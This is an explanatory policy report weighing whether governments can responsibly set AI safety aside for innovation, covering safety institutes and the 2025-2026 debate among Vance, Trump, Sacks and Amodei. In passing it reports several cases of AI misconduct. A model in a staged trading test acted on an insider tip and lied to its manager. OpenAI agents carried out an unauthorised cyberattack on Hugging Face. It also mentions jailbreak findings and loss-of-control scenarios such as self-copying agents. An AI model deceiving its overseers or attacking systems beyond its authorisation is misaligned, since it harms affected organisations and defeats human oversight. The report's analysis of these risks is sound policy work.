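# Whether governments can responsibly set AI safety aside for innovation and progress

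## What governments mean by AI safety, and the institutes they set up for it

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether people misuse them, they malfunction, or they escape human control. Since November 2023, several governments have set up small public bodies, called AI institutes in this report, to test the most capable models and study their risks. Since 2025, some of the same governments have argued that safety concerns must not slow AI's progress, and the institutes have had to serve both safety and progress.

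The conflict is easiest to see in a small institute's budget. The American institute gets $10 million a year, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). That money, and the staff's time, can go to finding out whether a new model would help someone build a weapon, or to helping companies write technical standards and win customers abroad. Authority is harder to split, because somebody has to decide whose judgment prevails when a worrying test result arrives a week before a launch.

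The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. Its current name uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute will both test for "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and serve industry, as its main contact in government and by guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

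The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises practical advice from France's institute on such choices, which is to settle first which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what result would change the next step. The advice is sensible, but by that standard much safety testing will look like poor value if nobody has to act on the results.

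### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped produce, calls an AI system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. A chatbot that refuses to help a novice make a nerve agent, even when the novice rephrases the question, is safer in that respect than one that gives in.

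Engineers use "AI security" to mean that outsiders cannot break into a system or steal the model. Governments have lately used it for a narrower set of safety risks, those that involve weapons, crime and foreign threats. In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the new name, lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as risks. That list covers a model that finds holes in a hospital's network for a criminal, but not one that gives poorer teenagers worse career advice, which the institute had measured a year earlier. The AI Safety Institute (2024) told a model about a teenager who liked French and history. The model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were described as affluent,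 and 13% of the time when they were described as less affluent.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. One example is Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which British testers were examining in October 2026 according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, though newer models will soon overtake it. An institute responsible for frontier models therefore has to keep testing new ones, because last year's results are a weak guide to this year's models.

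Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Apollo Research, a research group, demonstrated a failure of alignment for a British summit in 2023. It put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, pressured it over poor results, then had a "colleague" pass it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and often lied about it to its manager. This was one staged example, and the AI Safety Institute drew no conclusion about how often such behaviour would occur in real use.

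Loss of control is more drastic than misalignment because AI systems act against human intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. A trading agent that lies is misaligned, but someone can still unplug it. A clear case of loss of control would be an agent that copied itself onto machines its operators could not reach and kept running after they switched off the original. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, lists abilities that might lead to loss of control, including deceiving human operators and adapting to their attempts to intervene.

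Ministers have to make decisions about AI safety with little evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" because rules introduced too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed to harm. A safety institute can help governments get some of that evidence sooner.

### From access to publication

Institutes usually get access to models through agreements that companies sign voluntarily. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let American testers examine models before their public release. By then the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal from the public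 version shows little about what the model could do for someone who got past the refusal. The British institute said in 2024 that it lacked the capacity to evaluate every release, and that it chose models by their likely danger, based partly on the computing power used in training and how widely available the models would be.

Testing methods range from cheap to expensive. Automated question sets give a broad but shallow measure of a model's knowledge in fields such as microbiology. If the scores look worrying, specialists try to draw dangerous help from the model or break its safeguards, which is called red-teaming. A human uplift study then compares what people can do with the model against what they can do with existing tools such as internet search, since a model that only repeats search results adds little danger. For agents, which plan and use tools with little supervision, testers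 set longer tasks and need to watch every step. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent testing, told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent had booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake along the way.

Such tests can measure progress as well as danger. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that British testers took longer to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, in newer models. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation and the next. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of attack.

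The results go to the developer as advice, without any guarantee of accuracy, and the company decides what to fix. Companies at least acknowledge the results in writing. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's published documentation for their 2026 models lists several vulnerabilities that the British institute found. Results also go to government, and in Washington they reach other agencies through a taskforce of national security specialists.

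Publication is the last step, and institutes sometimes skip it. The British institute keeps details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes only selected results, leaving out proprietary and national security material. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of testing and made no policy recommendations. Canada's institute has since argued for disclosing as much as possible about a test's aims and methods while withholding weapons-related data and working jailbreaks. This seems about right in principle but will be hard to apply in particular cases.

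None of this lets an institute stop a release. The UK government wrote in its institute's founding paper that the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the first American and Japanese institutes also lacked regulatory power, and thought this had spared them bureaucracy and political trouble. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, treats the lack of power as a weakness because the institutes cannot compel the access or action that the most serious scenarios require. Both works also warn of regulatory capture, because testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access have a reason not to upset it.

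AI institutes do less than the US road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Most of the institutes test models, some publish the results, and hardly any set standards. They also do not control their access to the models. In September 2026, press reports said that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* confirms that testing had resumed by 12 October, but the episode showed how little the British side could do about the interruption.

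A government may have other ways to block a model, such as export controls. The US Commerce Department used these against two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, in 2026. The department's own institute had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, but according to Transformer, those tests seem to have had little influence on the outcome.

### How the first institutes began

The idea of a government AI safety institute came from the UK. In April 2023 the UK government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million. On 2 November it made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, announcing the change in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* at the end of a two-day international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute's official mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

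The United States announced its own institute the same month. It grew out of an executive order by President Biden, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, and was much smaller than Britain's from the start. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues reported that the US institute had about a dozen staff and $10 million, while Britain's had dozens of researchers and around £100 million. Japan set up an institute in February 2024. Canada and France also set up their own bodies, Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, and the European Union assigned similar work to its AI Office, which also enforces the EU's AI law and so has powers that the others lack.

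In May 2024 these governments and a few more agreed to form an international network. By July 2026 it had ten members, including Kenya and South Korea. By then the word "safety" was going out of use. The American institute dropped it from its name in June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026). The network did the same in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations*.

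Governments have set up AI safety institutions faster than they have developed the means to act on what those institutions find. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation, but fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling how companies deploy AI or for reporting incidents.

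### Four ways to set safety aside

People who argue over whether a government has "set safety aside" may have quite different decisions in mind.

A government can decline to study a risk. When the British institute changed its name, it also announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. After a decision like this, the risk remains but one well-equipped group stops studying it. The decision is easy to make and hard to criticise later, since nobody knows what the missing work would have found.

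A government can study a risk without publishing the results. In June 2026, the US administration stopped the country's AI institute from publishing its assessments, but the institute's testers continued their work, according to Transformer. Officials may therefore know about a weakness in a model when a hospital buying that model does not.

A government can test AI systems, and even publish the results, without giving anyone the power to act on them. Governments have normally designed their AI safety institutes this way since 2023.

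Finally, a government can postpone binding rules and rely on promises. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and two months later the Associated Press found that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. A government can also postpone rules while it gathers evidence to base them on. The British institute's founding paper presented its research as groundwork for regulation. Three years later, a long time in this field, ministers announced changes to a pending cyber security bill in October 2026 to cover loss-of-control risks and the reporting of serious incidents.

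A government can do one of these things without doing the others. As of late 2026, Britain studies the most serious risks and publishes some of what it learns, but its institute still cannot stop a model from being released.

### What would make it responsible

Every government sets some risks aside because no institute can test for everything. The important question is whether it does so responsibly. Five criteria help define "responsibly" here, though none of them comes from a law or an official framework.

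1. The government examined the evidence first. A minister who has read the test results and judged a danger small is in a different position from one who never asked for the tests.
2. People could reverse the harm. A company can correct a careers chatbot. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone may download, after the copies have spread.
3. Someone else is handling the risk. The British founding paper named other bodies already working on bias and similar harms, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. Dropping bias is easier to defend if they have the money and the access to carry on.
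4. The government can revisit the decision in time. In December 2025 British testers estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. Even at that rate, a minister who reviews the matter once a year will meet models that handle tasks nearly three times as long.
5. Those exposed to the risk had a say. Secrecy makes this difficult, and borders make it worse: the first institutes all belonged to rich countries, while the models go almost everywhere.

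These are matters of degree, and the second should affect how we judge the rest. If a harm is permanent, promising to review the decision next year helps very little, so the evidence for ignoring the risk has to be stronger. The minister with $10 million could probably move two people from bias research to standards work and pass. Ending the weapons tests because a defence agency is expected to take them over would pass only if the agency does so.

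Governments and their critics give three main answers to whether governments can responsibly set AI safety aside for innovation. One is that safety concerns must not slow AI down. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took this position when he promised, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The second is that governments cannot set unsolved safety problems aside because, as the UK government wrote in 2023, the ability to build powerful systems has outrun the ability to make them safe. The third is that the conflict between safety and innovation is mostly false, since the economic gains depend on managing the risks. The British government made this argument for giving the institute another £120 million in October 2026, as AFP reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard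 against AI risks*.

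## The case that safety concerns must not slow AI progress

US Vice President JD Vance made the best-known version of this case on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than safety, which had been the subject of the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park.

In the speech transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance made four main points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would look after workers. The case against safety rules rests mostly on the point about regulation. Vance compared AI with the steam engine and said a new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. He complained that small firms face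 endless legal costs under the EU's data protection law, and that some of them block European users. He also told the other leaders to be suspicious when a very large company asks for safety rules, because the rules may serve the company better than the public.

Vance ended with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword the day before. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but incredible tools for liberty in the right ones, and that countries that held themselves back on AI would endanger what the American founders had begun. He conceded that "this doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window", but said that focus mattered. His position is therefore a claim about priorities, but he did not say which concerns could wait or who would look after them in the meantime.

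### The replies of September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him. Within three days, President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and presidential adviser David Sacks had all told them that government would not slow that growth for them.

Trump's reply hardened overnight. He told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). The next day he posted that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). In the same post, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a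 strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

Johnson was calmer. He told CNN that companies were responsible for making their models safe, and that Congress should not impose an emergency moratorium because China would then overtake the United States. TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* reported that he also invited the companies to work out "the right balance" with lawmakers. Two days later he went further and said that the companies "can self-regulate", according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He has supported some rules. Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race* reported that in March he called for a single national framework that would protect children and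 use existing structures to set safeguards, while warning government against "the siren song of control".

Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March 2026, gave the most developed answer. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He wrote that their two companies were the frontier, so they needed no permission, no suspension of antitrust law and no government approval process. In a 14 September interview with CBS News, published as *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he said, "If you can't control it, then don't do it," as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

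This is a fair challenge to any company that keeps building what it says it fears. A company can hold back a dangerous model at any time, but a rival may not do the same, and customers may then leave. Sacks proposed that the two companies "agree not to build" superintelligence. But an agreement between competitors about what to build might cause trouble under antitrust law, and he had told them to stop asking for relief from that law. He did not explain this, but he may believe that antitrust law already allows such an agreement, or that each company would stop if it saw the other stop.

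### The strong claim and the moderate claim

Some opponents of a slowdown believe the risks are a hoax, so there is nothing to weigh against progress. More moderate opponents accept that the risks are real but think rules made now would do more harm than good.

Trump is the main holder of the strong view, though his government has not acted on it consistently. It blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for a couple of weeks in June 2026 because it feared users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. This suggests the administration does not think all AI risk is imaginary. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump in a phone call that there was too much alarm, but he usually calls the risks "overblown", which is a milder claim.

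The others are moderates. Sacks said on a podcast in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that companies were hyping them beyond the evidence. The quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan account favorable to Sacks. Johnson speaks of balancing national security against making sure models are safe. Vance's concession in Paris makes him a moderate too.

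The strong claim is easy to answer. A government would need to be nearly certain that a severe risk is zero to justify ignoring it altogether, and Trump gave no evidence for that in his posts. The moderate claim is harder to answer because its supporters have five arguments that don't depend on each other.

### Delay costs lives and income

If AI will bring large benefits and a safety rule postpones them, the people who would have benefited during the delay permanently lose those benefits. A government that counts only the harms of going too fast ignores their loss.

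If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and a drug found with AI's help would prevent a fifth of those deaths, a rule that delays the drug by a year results in 20,000 more deaths. Delay also reduces income. If AI would add half a percent to the output of a $30 trillion economy, waiting a year costs $150 billion. These figures are invented, but the reasoning is sound, and it is easy to neglect because nobody can name the 20,000 people. Vance had something like this in mind when he promised that AI would make doctors and nurses better at treating disease, though he gave no figures.

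The argument is weakest where it assumes that the rule delays the drug by a whole year. On the same figures, a two-week test before a model's release would lead to about 770 deaths if patients got the drug two weeks later. The delay to patients would often be shorter, and there may be none if the drug has to wait months for trial volunteers or factory space anyway. A rule about cyberattacks or weapons also might not affect drug research.

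Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of dramatic AI forecasts, argues in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that the effects of more capable models will take decades to arrive because so many bottlenecks stand in the way. If he is right, postponing the newest models by a few months does much less harm than Vance feared. People who want no delay at all therefore cannot easily use both Narayanan's argument and Vance's.

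Delay can also make people less safe. Hospitals and power companies need good AI to find the holes in their own networks, and a rule that denies them access may leave them exposed to attackers who build their own AI. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, opposes slowing down for this reason, even though it rejects the idea that AI resembles earlier inventions. But if defenders get a model some weeks before the public does, the delay helps them, so the remedy need not be immediate release to everyone.

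The argument from delay is strong against a long, general moratorium, which Johnson was mostly talking about, but it is a poor reason to refuse a short test of a single model.

### Early rules rest on speculative harms

A rule costs money from the day it takes effect, but the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen. The argument is that a government should therefore wait until someone can show that the harm is likely. Sacks took this position in 2025, when he said there was "simply no evidence" for such a high level of concern.

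Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make a more careful version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether it is really zero and further observation could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of striking the earth in 2032. Its course was already set, and more measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is different because further observation cannot tell us whether it will happen.

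Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well with less important ones, so a system that took orders too literally would fail long before it had much power. A system that deceives its testers is more worrying, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and think AI can help to detect it.

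History offers some support for this case. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026, describes what happened after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information on the internet, but the version that passed was much narrower. The US government also restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later abandoned most of these efforts, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

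The asteroid comparison supports less than it seems to. Astronomers kept measuring YR4, which required funding for telescopes. The equivalent for AI is to fund the institutes that test models and to make companies disclose what they know. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask for "proactive evidence gathering and transparency", so a minister who cites them as a reason to stop gathering evidence has misread them. Their argument also doesn't cover laws about harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes, as a reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell pointed out.

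There is also more evidence than there was in 2025. In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that nobody had authorized. Trusting a system with small decisions before large ones gives little protection when the system does something nobody trusted it to do. One attack on one company is far less serious than human extinction, but it makes it difficult to keep saying there is "no evidence" for loss of control in general.

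In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) now calls the whole framework correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. According to Sacks's September post, OpenAI and Anthropic already claim that this process is widening their lead. The companies may be exaggerating. Sacks admitted that he did not know what they saw in their laboratories, and an outsider would need access to find out. This need for access is an argument for testing, whether or not one supports binding rules.

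### Safety rules serve incumbents

Regulatory capture happens when established firms shape rules so that the burden falls mainly on their rivals. Paperwork has much the same effect even without a conspiracy. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a startup with $10 million in revenue spends half its revenue on it, while a company with $10 billion spends 0.05%. The large company also has lawyers and lobbyists to help write the rules. A government that wants competition should therefore distrust safety rules that large companies request.

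Sacks has made this charge most forcefully. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". By August 2026 he was attacking a proposed organisation that would test and approve models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences in America, and predicted that models would wait in line there while China moved ahead. In September he added that METR, a group that evaluates AI models, was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent, and that it should not police companies far from the frontier.

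This argument mostly fails if the rules exempt small firms. Suppose a law covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The startup then pays nothing, while the large company still pays its $5 million. Only the companies that asked for Sacks's DMV have models waiting in line there, and his complaint about policing companies behind the frontier no longer applies.

Some of this argument still holds. A growing company might keep its revenue just below the threshold. Large customers might demand the official certificate from every supplier, including exempt ones. Evaluators with close ties to one company may write tests that suit that company's methods, and no revenue threshold would prevent this. These are good reasons to choose the threshold and the evaluators carefully, but they do not show that there should be no rules.

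Trump and Sacks also disagree about whether regulation would hurt or help the industry leaders calling for it. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thinks these executives want regulation because it would entrench them.

Amodei answered the capture charge in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic works with tens of thousands of startups and that harming them would make no sense for the company, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*, a report in Indonesian. His answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the startups he mentions are customers and the capture charge is about startups that would build competing models.

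People's motives for supporting or opposing a safety rule are little help in judging whether the danger is real. A manufacturer of fire doors stands to profit from the stricter fire codes it lobbies for, but the buildings may still be unsafe. Legislators have to examine the danger itself, preferably with evidence from someone who has no financial stake in the decision.

### Firms already face liability and criminal law

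A company that has to pay for the harm its products cause, and loses customers when they misbehave, already has good reasons to make them safe. It also knows its own models better than any official does, so an approval process would add delay but little safety. Sacks relied on this argument when he told Amodei and Altman that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. After the Hugging Face attack, he wrote that it was simply good business to give up some raw power for reliability.

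This probably works well for ordinary harms. A company whose software loses a customer's files can compensate the customer, and will want to avoid having to do so again.

Liability works less well as a deterrent once the harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a firm worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the firm's own expected loss is only $1 billion, because it cannot lose more than the $100 billion it has. If a precaution costing $3 billion would remove the danger completely, it would be worth taking for society but not for the firm. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could soon do damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which is enough for the problem to arise. His figure is a worried executive's guess, but any large enough harm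 would defeat this kind of deterrence. A government could require companies to insure themselves for larger sums, but that would be a safety rule, which the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

Liability also depends on somebody tracing the harm to its source. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. When a self-driving car hits someone, everybody knows which company made the car. Researchers still argue over whether social media feeds cause the wider social ills that people blame on them, and market pressure has done little to change the feeds. AI will probably produce cases of both kinds.

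The law varies from place to place. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that from 9 December 2026 the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. This means an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. Sacks recommends something similar, but he wants liability to take the place of an approval process, whereas the EU has it in addition to its AI law.

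Trump's claim about existing powers is partly right. His government blocked the two Anthropic models, but it relied on export controls because the United States had no law specifically on AI safety. Those controls exist to keep sensitive goods from foreigners, and they do not specify which test a model must pass or how a developer can get a ban lifted. For a company trying to plan a launch, this could easily be worse than a published rule. Criminal law is limited in a different way, because prosecutors usually have to show that somebody meant to do harm or was seriously reckless, which may not be true of a developer whose model does something nobody foresaw.

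### Problems are best found and fixed in use

The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer made the best-known case for this approach in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation*. He argued that people should be free by default to try new technologies, with governments dealing with problems as they appear, unless someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the same reasoning in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* to praise the Paris speech as a rejection of European-style precaution.

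Proponents argue that developers cannot foresee how people will use a product, and that people learn which harms are real by using it and can then repair them. In their view, requiring permission in advance therefore blocks many harmless uses to stop a few bad ones, and still misses other bad ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor explain why training models to refuse harmful requests misses some. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into giving up a password may ask a model for a persuasive email, and so may a marketing department. Whether the email is harmful depends on the sender's plan, which the request need not reveal. A model must therefore either refuse honest users too or help some criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences belong in email filters, safer browsers and staff training. They call this approach resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand harm and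 recover from it. They do not object to training models to refuse, which can put off casual wrongdoers, but they do not expect it to stop determined ones.

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is cybersecurity. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, software makers patched faster and paid people to report flaws, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Defenders have also made good use of fuzzers, programs that automatically search for flaws at a scale no human can match and that have been freely available for years. But the change was painful. Kapoor and Narayanan write that for a time fifteen-year-olds could take down leading online shops and search engines, and they accept that government action might have reduced the damage.

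Self-driving cars are a harder example for opponents of regulation. Waymo was cautious and now leads in safety, while Cruise moved faster, had worse results and was set to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety helped decide which companies succeeded, but they also say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. Companies were learning by running cars on the road, and a regulator could stop a company that learned too slowly. Thierer's default would not require such a regulator to exist beforehand.

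Learning from use also requires that early failures be small enough to survive. If a faulty car hits a cyclist, investigators can find the cause and the company can fix every other car. A flaw in a model that runs on most people's devices could cause trouble everywhere at once, before anyone could learn from it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it may be little comfort that a careless company will eventually go out of business if it is so powerful that it "might take down civilization with it". They treat this mainly as a problem of concentrated power and recommend spreading the power out. That would help with a single dominant company, but it would do less to address the risk of a biological attack, where even the first failure could be catastrophic.

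For biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic biology products, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to misuse AI so that others can close the gaps. These measures are sensible. Because they have to be in place before the first attack, this kind of resilience is a form of precaution. It differs from the rules Vance objected to mainly in putting the burden on laboratories, suppliers and public agencies instead of AI developers.

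Kapoor and Narayanan have practical reasons for preferring it. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restricting the best ones would delay the spread of their capabilities by a few months at most. For a longer delay, a government would have to control which models people may share, and perhaps where researchers may travel. They want a higher standard of proof for measures that act on predicted harms, restrict people who have done nothing wrong, or bypass the normal process of making law. The June ban on Anthropic's models arguably did all of these, and it came from an administration that says it prefers light-touch regulation. They would require fairly little proof for voluntary testing before release, because it could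 give defenders time to prepare.

Resilience also requires funding and coordination between agencies, because schools, hospitals, small businesses and power grids need help to test and repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not known for this kind of work and call its record so far underwhelming. In May 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the argument support.

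## The case that unresolved safety problems cannot be set aside

Dario Amodei takes seriously the harm that delay can do, because he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and his father died of an illness that became curable shortly afterwards. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), the essay Trump and Sacks were answering, he argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safeguards can keep up.

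Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was July's attack on Hugging Face. It did little damage, but Amodei thought a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could do a great deal. He predicted that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

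In 2023 he saw little sense in slowing down, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He wrote that working on the alignment of those early models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study those behaviors. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk.

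### What Amodei asked for

Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this at once, and he asked governments to require it of the others. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that the evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with antitrust waivers where needed. He wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with narrow bans such as one on AI help with biological weapons.

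Amodei had asked for less in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration must approve. It proposed that a qualified third party test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only because of those dangers, and with safeguards against political favouritism.

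In the same essay, Amodei asks regulators to move faster on the products of AI. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he wants agencies to accept AI simulation in place of some slow experiments. This partly answers the argument that AI safety rules lead to patients' deaths, because a government could save patients far more time by speeding up drug approval than by skipping a two-week test of a model.

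The aircraft comparison doesn't account for the harm an AI model can do before its release, which may explain why he went further in September. Regulators approve a plane before it carries passengers, but a rule that applies only when an AI model is released would miss what happens earlier. Sharma (2026) points out in *From AI race to AI brakes* that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests. Such a rule would also miss a company using a model it never sells to build the next one.

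On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would apply earlier in a model's development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. They might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, and would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

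Anthropic has voluntarily done some of this on a smaller scale. Its own waiting period is 14 days, and it delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. We can't tell from that number how serious the issues were, but it suggests that some of the best uses of extra time are mundane.

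The promise about evaluators has gone less smoothly. Punto Informatico's Italian report *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says that six METR researchers have had employee-like access since mid-October. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have withheld full access to protect their intellectual property.

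### How far the other companies agreed

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the September essay within two days, but they did not endorse the same thing.

Altman came closest, agreeing on the need to pace frontier AI development and also promising to admit independent evaluators. The next day he added that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks.

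Hassabis called the essay "the right path forward" but said the details needed work, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported. In July he had proposed an industry standards body that would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that rivals review each other's models before release. But he then said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A company that did this could still use its strongest model to build a stronger one, which is the process that alarmed Amodei. The leaders therefore agreed much more about giving outsiders access than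 about slowing down.

### Scientists outside the companies

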